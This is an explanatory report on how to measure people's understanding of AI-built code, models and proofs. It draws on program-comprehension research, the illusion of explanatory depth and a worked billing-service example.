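# Measuring how well humans understand AI-built systems

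## What does it mean to understand a system that AI built?

Measuring human understanding of AI-built systems means finding out how well the people responsible for a program, a trained model or a research result can predict, explain, change and repair it when AI did much of the work of making it. The subject draws on research into how programmers read code, studies of technicians and control-room operators, philosophy and measurement theory. It has become urgent because coding agents, AI tools that edit and run a codebase themselves while the user instructs and reviews, now write most of the code at some leading AI companies. A person can accept an agent's code without working out what it should do and why. In earlier decades, a person generally had to write code for it to exist, and *The Substrate Collapse* (Wheeler, 2026) points out that writing it usually forced the author to work this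 out, at least for a while.

### What counts as AI-built

Code written by an agent is the clearest example of an AI-built system. The agent receives an instruction, writes the files and runs some tests. A person then accepts the result, perhaps after a careful review or just a skim.

A trained model also counts as an AI-built system, even when people set up its training. Engineers choose the data, the structure of the network and a score to improve, and an optimisation procedure then adjusts billions of numbers until the score is good. Nobody writes the rules that the finished model follows, so an engineer can know every line of the training program and still be unable to explain why the model refused one request and granted another.

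AI systems also produce research. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, according to *Open No More* (2026) by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow. Inside an AI company, the result may be a training recipe that an agent found by trying several hundred combinations of data and settings and choosing the one that scored best. The company can use the recipe the same day without anyone knowing which parts of it matter.

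### Four questions about a billing service

Suppose a small firm sells software by subscription and asks an AI agent to write its billing service. Every night the service works out which customers owe money, prorates the bill for anyone who switched plans mid-month, adds tax and charges the customers' cards.

Someone who knows *what* the service does can predict that a customer who moves from a 10-dollar plan to a 30-dollar plan halfway through the month will be billed 20 dollars before tax. Knowing *how* it does this also requires knowing that the service writes a "pending" entry in a ledger, requests payment from the card company, then marks the entry as paid. Knowing *why* means knowing that the service writes the entry first so that, if it crashes halfway, the next night's run won't charge the customer again. Someone who knows *what would happen if* the firm saved time by writing all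 the ledger entries in one batch at the end can predict that a crash would then lead to double charges.

People often have one of these kinds of understanding without the others. A support clerk may predict bills perfectly for years without ever seeing the code. An engineer may trace every step but not realize that the ledger entry was placed where it is for a reason. If a colleague wrote the code, the engineer can ask what the reason was. An AI agent will also give a reason when asked, but perhaps nobody at the firm considered that reason when accepting the design.

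### What the program text leaves out

*Programming as Theory Building*, by the computer scientist Peter Naur (1985), is the best-known account of what programmers know that their code doesn't contain. Naur held that the main product of programming is a "theory" in the programmers' heads, and that the program text and its documentation are secondary. He took the word from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. In Ryle's sense, someone who has a theory can do certain things well and can also explain them, justify them and answer questions about them.

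In Naur's account, the theory goes beyond the documents in three areas. First, the programmer can say which part of the world each part of the program matches, and which parts of the world the program rightly ignores. Second, the programmer can justify why each part of the program is as it is. Third, the programmer can respond well to a demand for change, which depends on seeing how the new demand resembles something the program already handles. For example, if the billing firm wants to let customers pause a subscription, the programmer has to judge whether a pause is more like a cancellation or a switch to a free plan. Naur thought that no set of rules could capture this sense of similarity, just as none can capture how people recognise a face or a tune.

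Naur's main evidence is the history of a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. One group had written a good compiler, and a second group set out to extend it with the full annotated text, long design notes and personal advice from the first. In several major cases the second group proposed patches that would have wrecked the compiler's structure, even though the documentation discussed at length the facilities they should have used. The first group saw the problem at once and offered simple solutions within the existing design. Some ten years later, after other programmers had worked on the extended compiler without that advice, the original structure was still visible but no longer useful. Naur's other case is an industrial monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. Programmers who had worked with it for years easily solved problems that customers' staff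 could not solve with full documentation.

Naur's two cases, both from his own experience or that of people he knew, are weak evidence that a program's theory *cannot* be written down. They better support the weaker claim that good documentation often fails to convey it. Naur also said that a program dies when the team that holds its theory dissolves, and that a new team cannot revive it from the documents alone. Coding agents give some reason to doubt that view, since they change unfamiliar programs from the text every day. They may reconstruct something like a theory, or they may add the sort of patches that the second group proposed. Either way, the people in charge do not acquire a theory just because an agent changed the program.

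Naur's metaphor matters for measurement because, as he remarks, a dead program may go on running and producing useful results. Its death shows only when somebody asks for a change and nobody can respond intelligently. In those terms, the billing service could be dead on its first night and still send out invoices.

### From the lines of code to the purpose

Naur treats a theory as having no inherent parts. Jens Rasmussen, in *Skills, Rules, and Knowledge*, offered a way to divide the matter up. Rasmussen, a Danish engineer who studied how people run and repair technical systems, observed that they can represent the same system at several levels of abstraction, from its physical form, through its functions, to its purpose. Surfing Complexity's *Up and down the abstraction hierarchy* (2022) explains the five levels with a car's accelerator. Its purpose is to make the car go faster; one level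 down is the transfer of power to the wheels and of information about how much power to send. Carried over to the billing service, the levels might look like this:

| Level | In the billing service |
|---|---|
| Functional purpose | The firm receives what its customers owe, and no more |
| Abstract function | Every charge matches a debt, and the totals balance |
| General functions | Splitting the month, adding tax, charging, retrying |
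| Physical functions | The particular routines, database tables and calls to the card company |
| Physical form | The lines of code and the machine they run on |

Moving up a level explains why something is there, and moving down explains how it happens. People looking for faults do both. *Function abstraction and meaning implications for sensemaking* (2017) recounts Rasmussen's observation that troubleshooters consider what a whole device is for in order to make sense of the relations among its parts. *Making Sense of the Abstraction Hierarchy in the Power Plant Domain* finds methodological and conceptual problems with the scheme, using examples from power plants. The scheme also fits software awkwardly, because software's "physical" levels are text. The levels are still useful as a checklist, since a test with questions only about lines of code misses the top levels.

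### Understanding as a grasp of what depends on what

Philosophers distinguish understanding from knowing single facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person can know that it is raining just by looking, while knowing very little about why it rains. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* quotes the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, who found that the word "understanding" has so many other uses that it is hard to say which state of mind her colleagues had been neglecting.

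According to one account, people understand a thing to the degree that they grasp an accurate and comprehensive model of what depends on what, within the thing and around it. This definition is specific enough to build tests on. Psychologists and software researchers use a similar concept, the mental model, which is the inner picture a person uses to predict and explain a system.

Grasping an explanation takes more than believing it, even when it is correct. A manager at the billing firm may read in the agent's summary that the ledger entry prevents double charging, believe it, and repeat it accurately to an auditor. But someone who knows only that sentence can't say whether the entry would still protect customers if two copies of the nightly job started at the same moment. Someone who grasps how the protection depends on the entry can work that out, along with other cases the summary never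 mentions. Some defenders of this account add that a person can understand without having an explanation at all, as when an operator reliably says which setting will alter which bills but can't put the reason into words. If they are right, a test that asks only for explanations will pass some people who are reciting and fail some who understand. Asking "what if" questions makes both errors less likely.

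### Verified is different from understood

People can verify that a result is correct, or have a machine do it, without understanding the result. For example, the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis in October 2026 was verified within a few days, but people did not yet understand it.

The exponential time hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true and false to n variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The hypothesis is that, for some constant c greater than zero, every algorithm for the problem needs time 2^(cn). OpenAI announced an AI-written proof that a faster algorithm exists. Fortnow's post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) gives its running time as 2 raised to a constant times n · log log n / √(log n), ignoring a factor that grows far more slowly. Since log log n / √(log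 n) shrinks towards zero as n grows, the exponent eventually falls below cn however small c is, and the hypothesis is false.

The paper came with a proof of a slightly weaker bound in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Formal proofs break an argument into steps so basic that a machine can confirm each one, so that, as Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it, accepting a proof no longer depends on expertise or persuasion. Fortnow considered the hypothesis dead, though he had not verified the proof himself. He recommended a different paper, by Ryan O'Donnell, to readers who wanted to understand the argument. O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had each already posted a version that aimed for simplicity over the best bound. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported an 18-page, self-contained proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass. These papers didn't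 change the conclusion that the hypothesis is false, but they made it easier to understand why. AI helped with that too, as Mazor and Pass state that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem.

OpenAI made the same distinction in its announcement of the result, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. It called its manuscripts "raw research data" and said that it had asked outside experts to organise groups to understand them. The mathematician Terence Tao splits the work into generating a proof, verifying it and digesting it. Panidapu's *A New Consciousness of Mathematics* reports that he described the last stage as "subjective and human-paced".

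Even before AI, people could check something without understanding it. In *Reading Messy Proofs* (Computational Complexity, 2026), Fortnow recalls spending many hours on a difficult manuscript as a new graduate student in 1985, until he felt he had checked every step. When his adviser asked for the intuition behind the proof, he "had nothing". He understood the result only years later, when he and a colleague wrote a different proof of it. Letovsky's *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility* (2026) suggests that much of what makes one proof easier to understand than another proof of the same result is its length, counted relative to concepts the reader already has. A proof or program gets shorter when its author expresses it in familiar terms and names a repeated pattern once. Letovsky offers this as a conjecture and has not tested it on readers. It implies that comprehensibility depends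 on both the text and the reader, since the same proof can be shorter for one reader than for another.

Verification also requires some understanding. Lean can confirm that a piece of code proves a formal statement, but a person must still judge whether that statement matches the theorem as expressed in ordinary language. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a formal mathematics blog, therefore advises readers to run some tests on AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Ordinary software is harder to verify. A passing test suite covers only the cases that somebody thought of, and *Comprehension Debt* (Osmani, 2026) points out that nobody writes a test to assert that an item should not turn transparent while a user drags it. The billing service could pass every test the agent wrote and still mishandle a currency that has no cents.

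### How much, by whom, for which task

One serious objection to this concern is that people already rely on many things they don't fully understand. Programmers have relied for decades on compilers they could not have written and libraries of ready-made code they have never read. Mathematicians cite theorems whose proofs they take on trust. Few airline passengers could explain how a wing works, but they board because flying has proved safe. Fortnow draws this comparison with flying in Computational Complexity's *Our Days Are Numbered* (2025) to play down the importance of proofs about machine learning. If a good record is enough for compilers and aircraft, perhaps it will be enough for whatever agents build.

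The objection is right that nobody needs to understand everything, so a measure shouldn't treat each unread line as a failure. But Naur's story was about a compiler, and people needed a theory of it to extend it, though not to use it. A widely used compiler also has a published definition of the language it translates, thousands of users who report its faults, and maintainers who can repair it. Only one firm uses last week's billing service, which has no track record and may have no maintainer who knows why the ledger entry comes first. Air travel's good record also owes a great deal to engineers and accident investigators who understand aircraft. The question is therefore who needs to understand the system, how much, and for which task. The firm's customers don't need to understand it, the support clerk needs to be able to predict bills, and whoever approves changes needs to know the reasons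 behind the design. If agents become reliable enough at repairs, the person approving changes may need to understand less too, at least where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

This report therefore defines understanding as what a person can correctly predict, explain, change or repair in a system, relative to a stated task. Cognitive debt, also called comprehension debt, should be defined relative to a task too. The term extends Ward Cunningham's 1992 metaphor of debt for software that ships quickly and needs more work later. Osmani defines it as the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any human understands, so every unread line adds to the debt, even if nobody will need to read it. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (Oertel, Klünder and Hebig, 2026) uses a more useful definition from Tavantzis and colleagues, in which the debt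 is the gap between people's understanding of a system and the understanding that their present or future work on it requires. By that definition, the billing firm has no debt for code it will never touch, but it has a good deal for the ledger if it plans to change card companies next month. Other researchers use the term for a decline in people's own thinking skills, which is a different problem.

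### Proxies, indicators and construct validity

Nobody can observe a mental model directly. The closest available evidence comes from a comprehension test, a task with a checkable answer set to measure how well a person understands a piece of code or a system. Such tests take time, so organisations tend to use a proxy, something easy to count that stands in for something hard to measure. Universities have long used paper counts this way. Fortnow (2026), in *How Will We Judge?*, quotes the saying "Deans can't read but they can count" and expects AI to make these counts an even poorer guide to the people who sign the papers. A group of theorists has proposed that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's recent works and examine how thoroughly the candidate understands them.

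An indicator is a measure that someone takes repeatedly to notice change and prompt action. The share of the billing firm's code that a person has reviewed is a proxy. It becomes an indicator when the firm calculates it every month and halts new features if it falls below some level. If the proxy is bad, the firm will then repeatedly make bad decisions based on it.

A proxy that is bad in this sense has low construct validity, the degree to which a measure captures the thing it is named after. Even a perfectly accurate count can have no construct validity. Wheeler, writing about records of who wrote which code, imagines that body temperature has stopped rising and falling with illness. A thermometer would still measure it correctly, but a doctor could no longer use the reading to tell who is sick. Direct tests need the same scrutiny. Oertel and colleagues measured comprehension by asking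 programmers to find faults planted in short programs, reasoning that the number of faults a person finds, and how quickly, reflect their mental model of the code. This plausibly measures whether someone knows how a program works, but a careful reader could find a misplaced "plus one" in the billing service and still approve the change that charges customers twice.

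## Can people judge their own understanding?

The easiest way to measure people's understanding is to ask them. A manager at the billing firm could ask the engineers each month, "How well do you understand the billing service, from 1 to 7?" and plot the average. Psychologists have tested such self-ratings for more than twenty years, and people tend to overrate their understanding of how things work.

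### The illusion of explanatory depth

In 2002 the psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil showed that people believe they can explain ordinary devices in more depth than they really can. They called this the illusion of explanatory depth. Their devices included zippers, speedometers, piano keys, sewing machines, quartz watches and helicopters. Ylikoski (2009), in *The Illusion of Depth of Understanding in Science*, describes the procedure:

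1. Participants learn to use a seven-point scale for rating their knowledge.
2. They rate how well they know how each device on a long list works.
3. They explain in detail how some of the devices work, then rate again how much they knew at the start.
4. They answer a question that experts consider central to understanding the device, and rate their initial knowledge again.
5. They read a short, thorough explanation by an expert and give a last rating.

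Participants explained four of the 48 items on the list, according to *Understanding, fast and shallow* (Gaviria and Corredor, 2024). Their ratings of their own understanding fell strongly after they tried to explain, and many were shocked at how little they knew. Gaviria and Corredor cite an effect size of 0.49, which another team calculated from two of the original studies. The average rating therefore fell by about half a standard deviation. If ratings follow a bell curve, a typical rating after explaining would be higher than only about 31% of the ratings before.

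People did much better at rating their knowledge of facts (such as national capitals), procedures (how to cook pasta) and stories (the plot of a film). Rozenblit and Keil suggested several reasons for the difference, which Ylikoski summarises. One is that people confuse what they remember with what they could work out by looking at the object. Another is that people who understand a device at a high level feel they also understand its details, so someone who knows what a car's brakes do assumes they also know how the brake lines and pads work. A third is that explanations have no obvious end. A person asked for the capital of Peru either comes up with a name or doesn't, but an explanation of a zipper can stop almost anywhere and still feel complete. Finally, people rarely have to explain devices, so they have few memories of failing to.

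Everyday language makes the confusion between levels worse. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* gives the example of someone pairing a phone with a Bluetooth speaker who asks "How does this work?" because they want to know which button to press, not how short-range radio works. Similarly, a support clerk who rates their understanding of the billing service as a 6 may be correctly judging how well they know how to use it.

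All of these reasons plausibly apply to code written by an agent. The engineer can open the file at any time, so the code seems familiar. The agent's summary covers the upper levels of the design. And when somebody wants an explanation, the agent usually supplies it, so the engineer gets even less practice at explaining.

### What the drop in ratings measures

The illusion of explanatory depth replicates well. Körner, Schütz and Petersen (2024), in *It doesn’t matter if you are in charge of the trees*, found it for devices in three preregistered studies with 607 people in total. They tested whether power makes the illusion worse and found only a small effect, although power made people more overconfident in general.

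The drop in ratings is harder to interpret. Researchers usually compare one self-rating with another and don't score the explanation itself. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers, Gretton and colleagues, 2023) reports three preregistered experiments in which participants explained one item and then re-rated their understanding of every item on a list. Ratings also fell for items they had not explained. For example, people thought they knew less about speedometers after trying to explain how a helicopter flies, and less about zippers after trying to explain how snow forms.

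In the second and third experiments, some participants copied out a description of a room instead of explaining anything. Their ratings also fell, and in the second experiment they fell about half as much as the ratings of people who had explained something. So part of the drop comes from being asked twice. People may reflect a little more the second time, or assume the researcher is repeating the question because their first answer was too high.

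Explaining still lowered ratings more than copying did, so the illusion still appeared in this test. But the size of the drop is a poor measure of how badly someone misjudged a particular device. If an engineer's rating falls from 6 to 4 after explaining the ledger, part of the drop may come from a general feeling of humility and part from answering the same question again.

### Does expertise help?

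Engineers may also misjudge their own understanding, even of engineering, though the evidence is thin. Gaviria and Corredor cite a study by Matthew Fisher and Keil in which people with degrees overestimated how well they could explain topics from their own field, such as object-oriented programming, but not everyday topics such as how WiFi works. People may assume that they still know what they once studied.

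People may also rate their understanding higher when they feel they ought to know something. This would be a problem at the billing firm, where the engineer responsible for the service has the strongest reason to claim to understand it. In earlier experiments, Gaviria and Corredor found that people overestimated their understanding more for topics they considered more desirable to know about. But the researchers found no direct effect of desirability in a 2024 experiment with 255 students, so whether this happens remains uncertain.

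Ylikoski argues that scientists are probably prone to the illusion as well. Journals give detailed rules for presenting data and methods but hardly any for presenting explanations. Scientists also depend on colleagues in other specialties, and a person's own sense of understanding is no guide to what a colleague understands. Ylikoski supports this with arguments rather than experiments, but the arguments apply closely to a team whose members each supervise agents working on a different part of a system. Ylikoski also describes the sense of understanding as a signal to stop looking for more information, so a reviewer who gets that signal too early will stop reading too early.

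AI tools could make the problem worse. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may feel they know whatever they could easily get from a search engine or an AI, and predicts that this illusion will grow as access gets easier. The prediction is plausible, but confirming it would take repeated tests over several years.

### Feeling that one understands an AI system

Researchers in explainable AI try to explain what a trained model does. They tend to assume that their explanations give users an accurate mental model of what the system can do, as *The Illusion of Competence* (2024) describes. In 2021, Michael Chromik and colleagues tested users of such explanations. According to the summary in *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), the users felt that they understood the model but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. This is better evidence of overconfidence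 than a drop in ratings, because a prediction is either right or wrong.

Some evidence suggests that people can judge their own understanding. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared several kinds of explanation and found that people's ratings of how easy each kind was to understand matched how well they understood what it stated. For example, ratings and understanding were both low for a description of the model's architecture, while people found a picture of its decision boundaries much easier.

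These results are compatible, because users can understand everything an explanation states and still draw wrong conclusions about what it leaves out. *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) treats this unwarranted generalisation as a separate problem from failing to follow the explanation, and names the illusion of explanatory depth as the main bias behind such misunderstanding. An engineer at the billing firm who rates their understanding of both the agent's summary and the ledger itself as a 6 might therefore be right only about the summary.

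### Programmers who thought AI had made them faster

The best-known evidence that programmers misjudge their own work with AI is about speed. In early 2025, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 real tasks in large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). They had worked on these projects for five years on average. Before each task, they forecast how long it would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI, and afterwards they reported how long the task had taken.

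Tasks took about 19% longer when AI was allowed. The programmers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after the trial they still estimated that it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts' predictions were even further off, with economists expecting a saving of 39% and machine-learning researchers 38%.

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, reanalysed METR's public data and estimated it at 19% or 24%, depending on the type of average. Lijo also calculated that AI could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The range is wide because nobody did the same task both with and without AI. A programmer who remembers AI saving an hour on some task may well be right, even though AI slowed the work overall.

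METR measured how well people judged their speed, not how well they understood their code. To say how much time AI saved, a programmer has to imagine doing the task without it, while someone rating their understanding of a ledger has no such comparison to make. The tools have also changed. Most participants used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, and Wheeler reports that METR believes AI tools probably did speed programmers up by early 2026, so the result is a poor guide to what AI does to speed today. It does show that experienced professionals can spend many hours with a tool and still be wrong about whether it is helping or hurting.

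### Calibration and resolution

The same programmers were wrong about the effect of AI, but they could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well. Their forecasts of how long each task would take had a correlation of 0.64 with the actual times when AI was allowed and 0.59 when it wasn't.

Self-ratings can be accurate in two separate ways. *Calibration* is whether people score about as well as they predict. For example, well-calibrated people who expect to answer eight out of ten questions correctly do answer about eight. *Resolution* is whether higher ratings go with better performance. Suppose three engineers predict how many of ten questions about the billing service they will answer correctly, then take the test. The table gives two possible sets of scores.

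| Engineer | Prediction | Score, case A | Score, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9 | 6 | 7 |
| Ben | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| Chloe | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Average | 8 | 5 | 8 |

In case A, calibration is poor because everyone scores three points below their prediction, but resolution is perfect. The firm could rely on the predictions to choose Ana to review a change to the ledger, but not to decide whether she understands the ledger well enough. In case B, the average prediction is exactly right but the order is backwards, so the firm would choose the person who understands the service least.

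The drop in ratings in Rozenblit and Keil's experiments is evidence of poor calibration. It doesn't show whether self-ratings can rank people, because the order would still be correct if everyone's rating were two points too high. METR's correlations are only weak evidence that programmers could rank their own understanding of different systems, because programmers find out how long a task took when they finish it, but may not find out for months that they misunderstood a design.

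If the gap in case A were always three points, the firm could subtract three, but it would have to test people to discover the gap and test them again to check that it hadn't changed. A monthly chart depends on the gap staying the same. If a new agent writes clearer summaries, the engineers' ratings might rise while their understanding of the code falls.

Overconfidence can also waste more time than underconfidence. Lijo gives a mathematical model of a person who checks AI-written drafts for errors and stops when further checking no longer seems worthwhile. Suppose finding an existing error takes five minutes on average. Someone who underestimates the AI's error rate tenfold then loses about 33 minutes per draft, including time lost later to missed errors, while someone who overestimates it tenfold loses only about 7 minutes, on unnecessary checking. These figures assume that errors are common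 enough for both people to do some checking. The model is about trust in the AI, but a reviewer who overrates their own understanding would probably stop too soon for similar reasons.

### Explain first, rate afterwards

An organisation that uses self-ratings should ask people to explain the system before they rate their understanding of it. At the billing firm, an engineer would close the code and the AI assistant and write down, step by step, how the service avoids charging a customer twice after a crash. The engineer would then predict what happens if the crash comes after the card company has taken the payment but before the service marks the entry as paid. The engineer would give a rating only after checking the prediction.

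Each step addresses one cause of the illusion. With the code closed, the engineer can't mistake what they are reading for what they remember. Writing the steps down makes it harder to describe only the general purpose, and the prediction has a definite end, which an explanation lacks. Rozenblit and Keil could also show their participants an expert's explanation, but there may be no expert on a service that an agent wrote last week. The engineer can often check against the software instead, by crashing a test copy of the service and seeing what it does.

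The firm should use the rating people give after explaining, not the change from their earlier rating, because Meyers and colleagues found that ratings fall somewhat even when people explain nothing. It should also ask equally hard questions each month, since a hard question about one part of the system could lower people's ratings of the rest.

Even then, the rating may be less inflated but still inaccurate. Ylikoski thought more practice at explaining things explicitly might improve people's sense of what they understand, but doubted it would be easy, because research on reading had found this sense hard to calibrate. The written explanation and the prediction are more useful than the rating, because a colleague can check whether they are right.

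## How do experiments test whether someone understands code?

Researchers have been testing programmers' explanations and predictions since the 1970s. *Considerations and Pitfalls in Controlled Experiments on Code Comprehension* (Feitelson, 2021) compares these experiments to a "challenge-response game". The experimenter challenges a person to understand some code, and the person must prove they understood it by performing a task. The choice of task determines what "understanding" means in that experiment.

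### How people read code

Researchers describe two main ways of reading code. In *bottom-up* reading, which Shneiderman and Mayer proposed in 1979, a programmer works out what a few statements do together, remembers them as one chunk, and combines chunks into larger ones until they cover the whole program. In *top-down* reading, which Ruven Brooks described in 1983, a programmer first guesses what the program is for, then tests and refines the guess against the code. Brooks used the term "beacons" for clues that support the guess, such as a variable named `tax_rate` for someone who expects a billing program to add tax.

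Later experiments supported parts of both theories, according to Wyrich's *Source Code Comprehension* (2023). In 1987, Pennington found that even experts understood the order of a program's steps before its purpose, which suggests they began bottom-up. Wiedenbeck found that beacons mainly helped experienced programmers. In 1995, von Mayrhauser and Vans combined several theories into an integrated model, in which readers switch between top-down and bottom-up reading as their knowledge allows. Qiao, Shihab and Hundhausen (2025) report in *A Systematic Literature Review of the Use of GenAI Assistants* that novices tend to read bottom-up because they have little background knowledge to guess from.

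People also differ in how much they read. In the 1980s Littman and colleagues asked programmers to modify a 250-line program that kept personnel records. Some traced the data through the whole program, while others read only what they thought the change required. The thorough readers learned how the parts affect each other when the program runs, and they made the change more successfully. An engineer who reviews only the lines an agent changed may miss such interactions.

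*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (2026) points out that these theories are hard to turn into predictions of how people will behave on different tasks. This may be why experimenters have seldom used them to choose their tasks.

### Four families of tasks

*40 Years of Designing Code Comprehension Experiments* (Wyrich, Bogner and Wagner, 2022) reviews 95 experiments, published between 1979 and 2019, in which people had to work out what particular lines of code meant. It sorts the tasks into four families, and some experiments used more than one.

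| Family | Experiments | Most common tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Giving information about code | 77 | Answering questions (33), predicting output (26), summarising (22) |
| Giving an opinion | 27 | Rating how easy the code is to understand (10) |
| Debugging | 11 | Finding a fault (7), fixing a fault (3) |
| Changing code | 8 | Filling in gaps (3), adding a feature (3), restructuring (2) |

The balance has hardly changed since. Arvan, De Silva and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Code Comprehension Proxies*, extended the counts to March 2026 and found 30 experiments that asked people to predict output but only four that asked them to add a feature. Experimenters therefore know much more about testing whether people can predict and explain what code does than about testing whether they can change or repair it.

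Even among tests that have people answer questions about code, the questions vary widely. Arvan and colleagues collected 111 questions from earlier experiments. Some asked what a variable was for or what value it would have at the end of a run, but 30 asked only about how the code was written, such as how many loops it had.

### Six questions about one function

Suppose the billing firm has a rule that customers who switch plans pay the old price up to the day before the switch and the new price from the day of the switch onwards. Its agent writes this function in Python:

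```python
def month_bill(old, new, day, days):
    before = old * day / days
    after = new * (days - day + 1) / days
    return round(before + after, 2)
```

Here `old` and `new` are the monthly prices of the two plans, `day` is the date of the switch, and `days` is the number of days in the month. An experimenter could ask an engineer any of these questions:

| Task | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
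| Syntax | How many inputs does the function take? | Four |
| Predicting output | What does `month_bill(30, 60, 11, 30)` return? | 51.0 |
| Summarising | What is the function for? | Billing a customer who changes plans during a month |
| Rating | How easy is it to understand, from 1 to 5? | No right answer |
| Debugging | Does the function follow the firm's rule? | No, it charges for the day of the switch at both prices |
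| Changing | Make the day of the switch free. | Use `day - 1` in the first calculation and remove `+ 1` from the second |

An engineer can pass some of these tests and fail others. Someone who puts the numbers into the formulas will get 51, even without knowing that the numbers are prices and dates. *What Makes Code Hard to Understand?* (2013) describes this kind of task as mentally simulating code "without necessarily understanding its purpose". Another engineer might see from the names that the function splits a month between two plans, summarise it correctly, and then predict 50, which is what it *should* return. Both might rate the function as very easy but miss the fault, because finding it requires comparing what the code does with what the firm wants.

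The last question can also expose this misunderstanding. An engineer who thinks the function charges for the day of the switch only once, at the new price, will only remove the `+ 1`. The customer in the example would then pay 49 dollars instead of 48, because the function would still charge the old price for that day.

### Correctness, time, ratings and brain scans

Experimenters also have to decide what to record. Of the 95 experiments, 70 recorded correctness, often as the share of questions a person answered correctly. Many recorded how long people took, assuming that those who understand code better answer faster, and others used people's own ratings. Wyrich and colleagues found that 37 experiments relied on a single kind of measure, which would be safe only if the different kinds agreed.

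Experiments test understanding with measures such as time and correctness, but common measures often don't agree with each other. In *Evidence Profiles for Validity Threats in Program Comprehension Experiments*, Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and colleagues (2023) found seven usable studies that had compared measures. Five supported the view that common measures don't correlate, and two contradicted it. Time and correctness correlated in some experiments but not in others, and the researchers could find no pattern that explained why.

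Arvan and colleagues compared 14 measures with expert judgement. Five professional engineers ranked eight Java functions, each about 20 lines long, by how hard they were to understand, and revised their rankings over three rounds after reading each other's reasons. The researchers then gave the same functions to 44 students and checked how closely each measure matched the experts' order, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse. The best measure was the time students took to predict a function's output. It scored 0.86, which means it put about 26 of the 28 possible pairs of functions in the same order as the experts did. The time taken to write a summary scored 0.71, and students' ratings of the code's difficulty scored 0.50. Correctness on syntax questions scored −0.37, so students tended to do slightly better on these questions when the function was harder.

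This result shows that students take longer over functions that experts find hard. It doesn't show that a student who answers quickly understands a function better than one who answers slowly, and the correlations were weaker and more variable for individual students. The billing firm could use response times to find functions that need simplifying, but it would have to check a particular engineer's answers to learn whether that engineer understands `month_bill`.

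Physiological measures have become popular too, and over a quarter of the experiments from 2010 to 2019 used them. Eye trackers record where people look and for how long. Electroencephalography (EEG) measures the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) indicates which brain regions are active by tracking changes in blood oxygen. In the first fMRI experiment on reading code, Siegmund and colleagues had people work out what code did and, for comparison, search code for syntax errors. Five regions were more active when people worked out what the code did, and other research had linked those regions to working memory, attention and language. A later experiment found less activity in the relevant regions when the code contained beacons.

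These methods help explain how people read, but they are poor tests of whether someone has understood. A person can concentrate hard on `month_bill` and still get it wrong. Muñoz Barón and colleagues found only two studies that compared physiological measures with people's time and accuracy, and neither found a correlation.

### Testing the tests

A task may also fail to test what its designer intended. Bartl, Wyrich and colleagues (2026), in *A Facet-Based Perspective on Code Comprehension Task Design for Empirical Research*, divide code comprehension into three facets so that experimenters can state which one they want to measure:

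- *Analysis* is working out what the individual parts of the code do, as in bottom-up reading.
- *Abstraction* is seeing how the parts serve an overall purpose, as in top-down reading.
- *Critical evaluation* is judging whether the code is correct, efficient and easy to follow.

In `month_bill`, calculating that `before` equals 11 takes analysis, realising that the function splits a month between two plans takes abstraction, and noticing that it charges for one day too many takes critical evaluation. The researchers derived these facets from tasks already in use and did not test whether the facets are separate abilities.

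They then wrote 12 tasks, labelled each with the facets it was supposed to test, and gave them to 34 graduate students. Ten of the 12 tasks needed revision. Many tasks meant to test several facets mostly tested analysis, because students concentrated on details.

Multiple-choice questions were easy to score but could hide confusion. One question asked about a loop whose variables had uninformative names. Students said the question was clear and suited their level. But the researchers also asked them to explain their choices, and the explanations showed that students often confused an item's position in a list with the item itself. They also looked at single items and missed the pattern the question was supposed to test.

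Questions with free-text answers worked well for critical evaluation. When the researchers asked students to evaluate a program and then to improve it, the students judged its readability and correctness and made useful suggestions. However, many suggested improvements when answering the first question, so the second added nothing. Free-text answers were also harder to score, because students gave answers the researchers hadn't anticipated, and three of the four researchers had to review them. The researchers then revised the tasks and tried them on eight more students, with clearly better results.

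Without the written explanations and the labels, these problems could easily have gone unnoticed. Bartl and colleagues give the example of a course meant to teach abstraction. If the test measures analysis instead, researchers could conclude that the course failed when they had never measured its effect. A company could make the opposite mistake if its engineers' scores on a regular test stayed steady while they gradually stopped understanding what the code was for.

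### How scores can mislead

Researchers often warn that some feature of their experiment may have distorted the results, but they rarely know by how much. Muñoz Barón and colleagues counted 409 such warnings in the 95 experiments, and only 31 of them cited any evidence.

Experimenters use short pieces of code so that people can finish in about an hour. One experiment used programs of 3 to 24 lines. It is unclear how much length matters within that range, since six studies found that it affected comprehension and seven found that it didn't. All the studies that tested only experts found no effect. But *Put The “Code” Back In “Code Comprehension Study”* (Chin and Holmes, 2026) finds that length correlates heavily with earlier comprehension metrics, so some experiments that attributed differences in comprehension to another feature of the code may have been comparing long code with short code.

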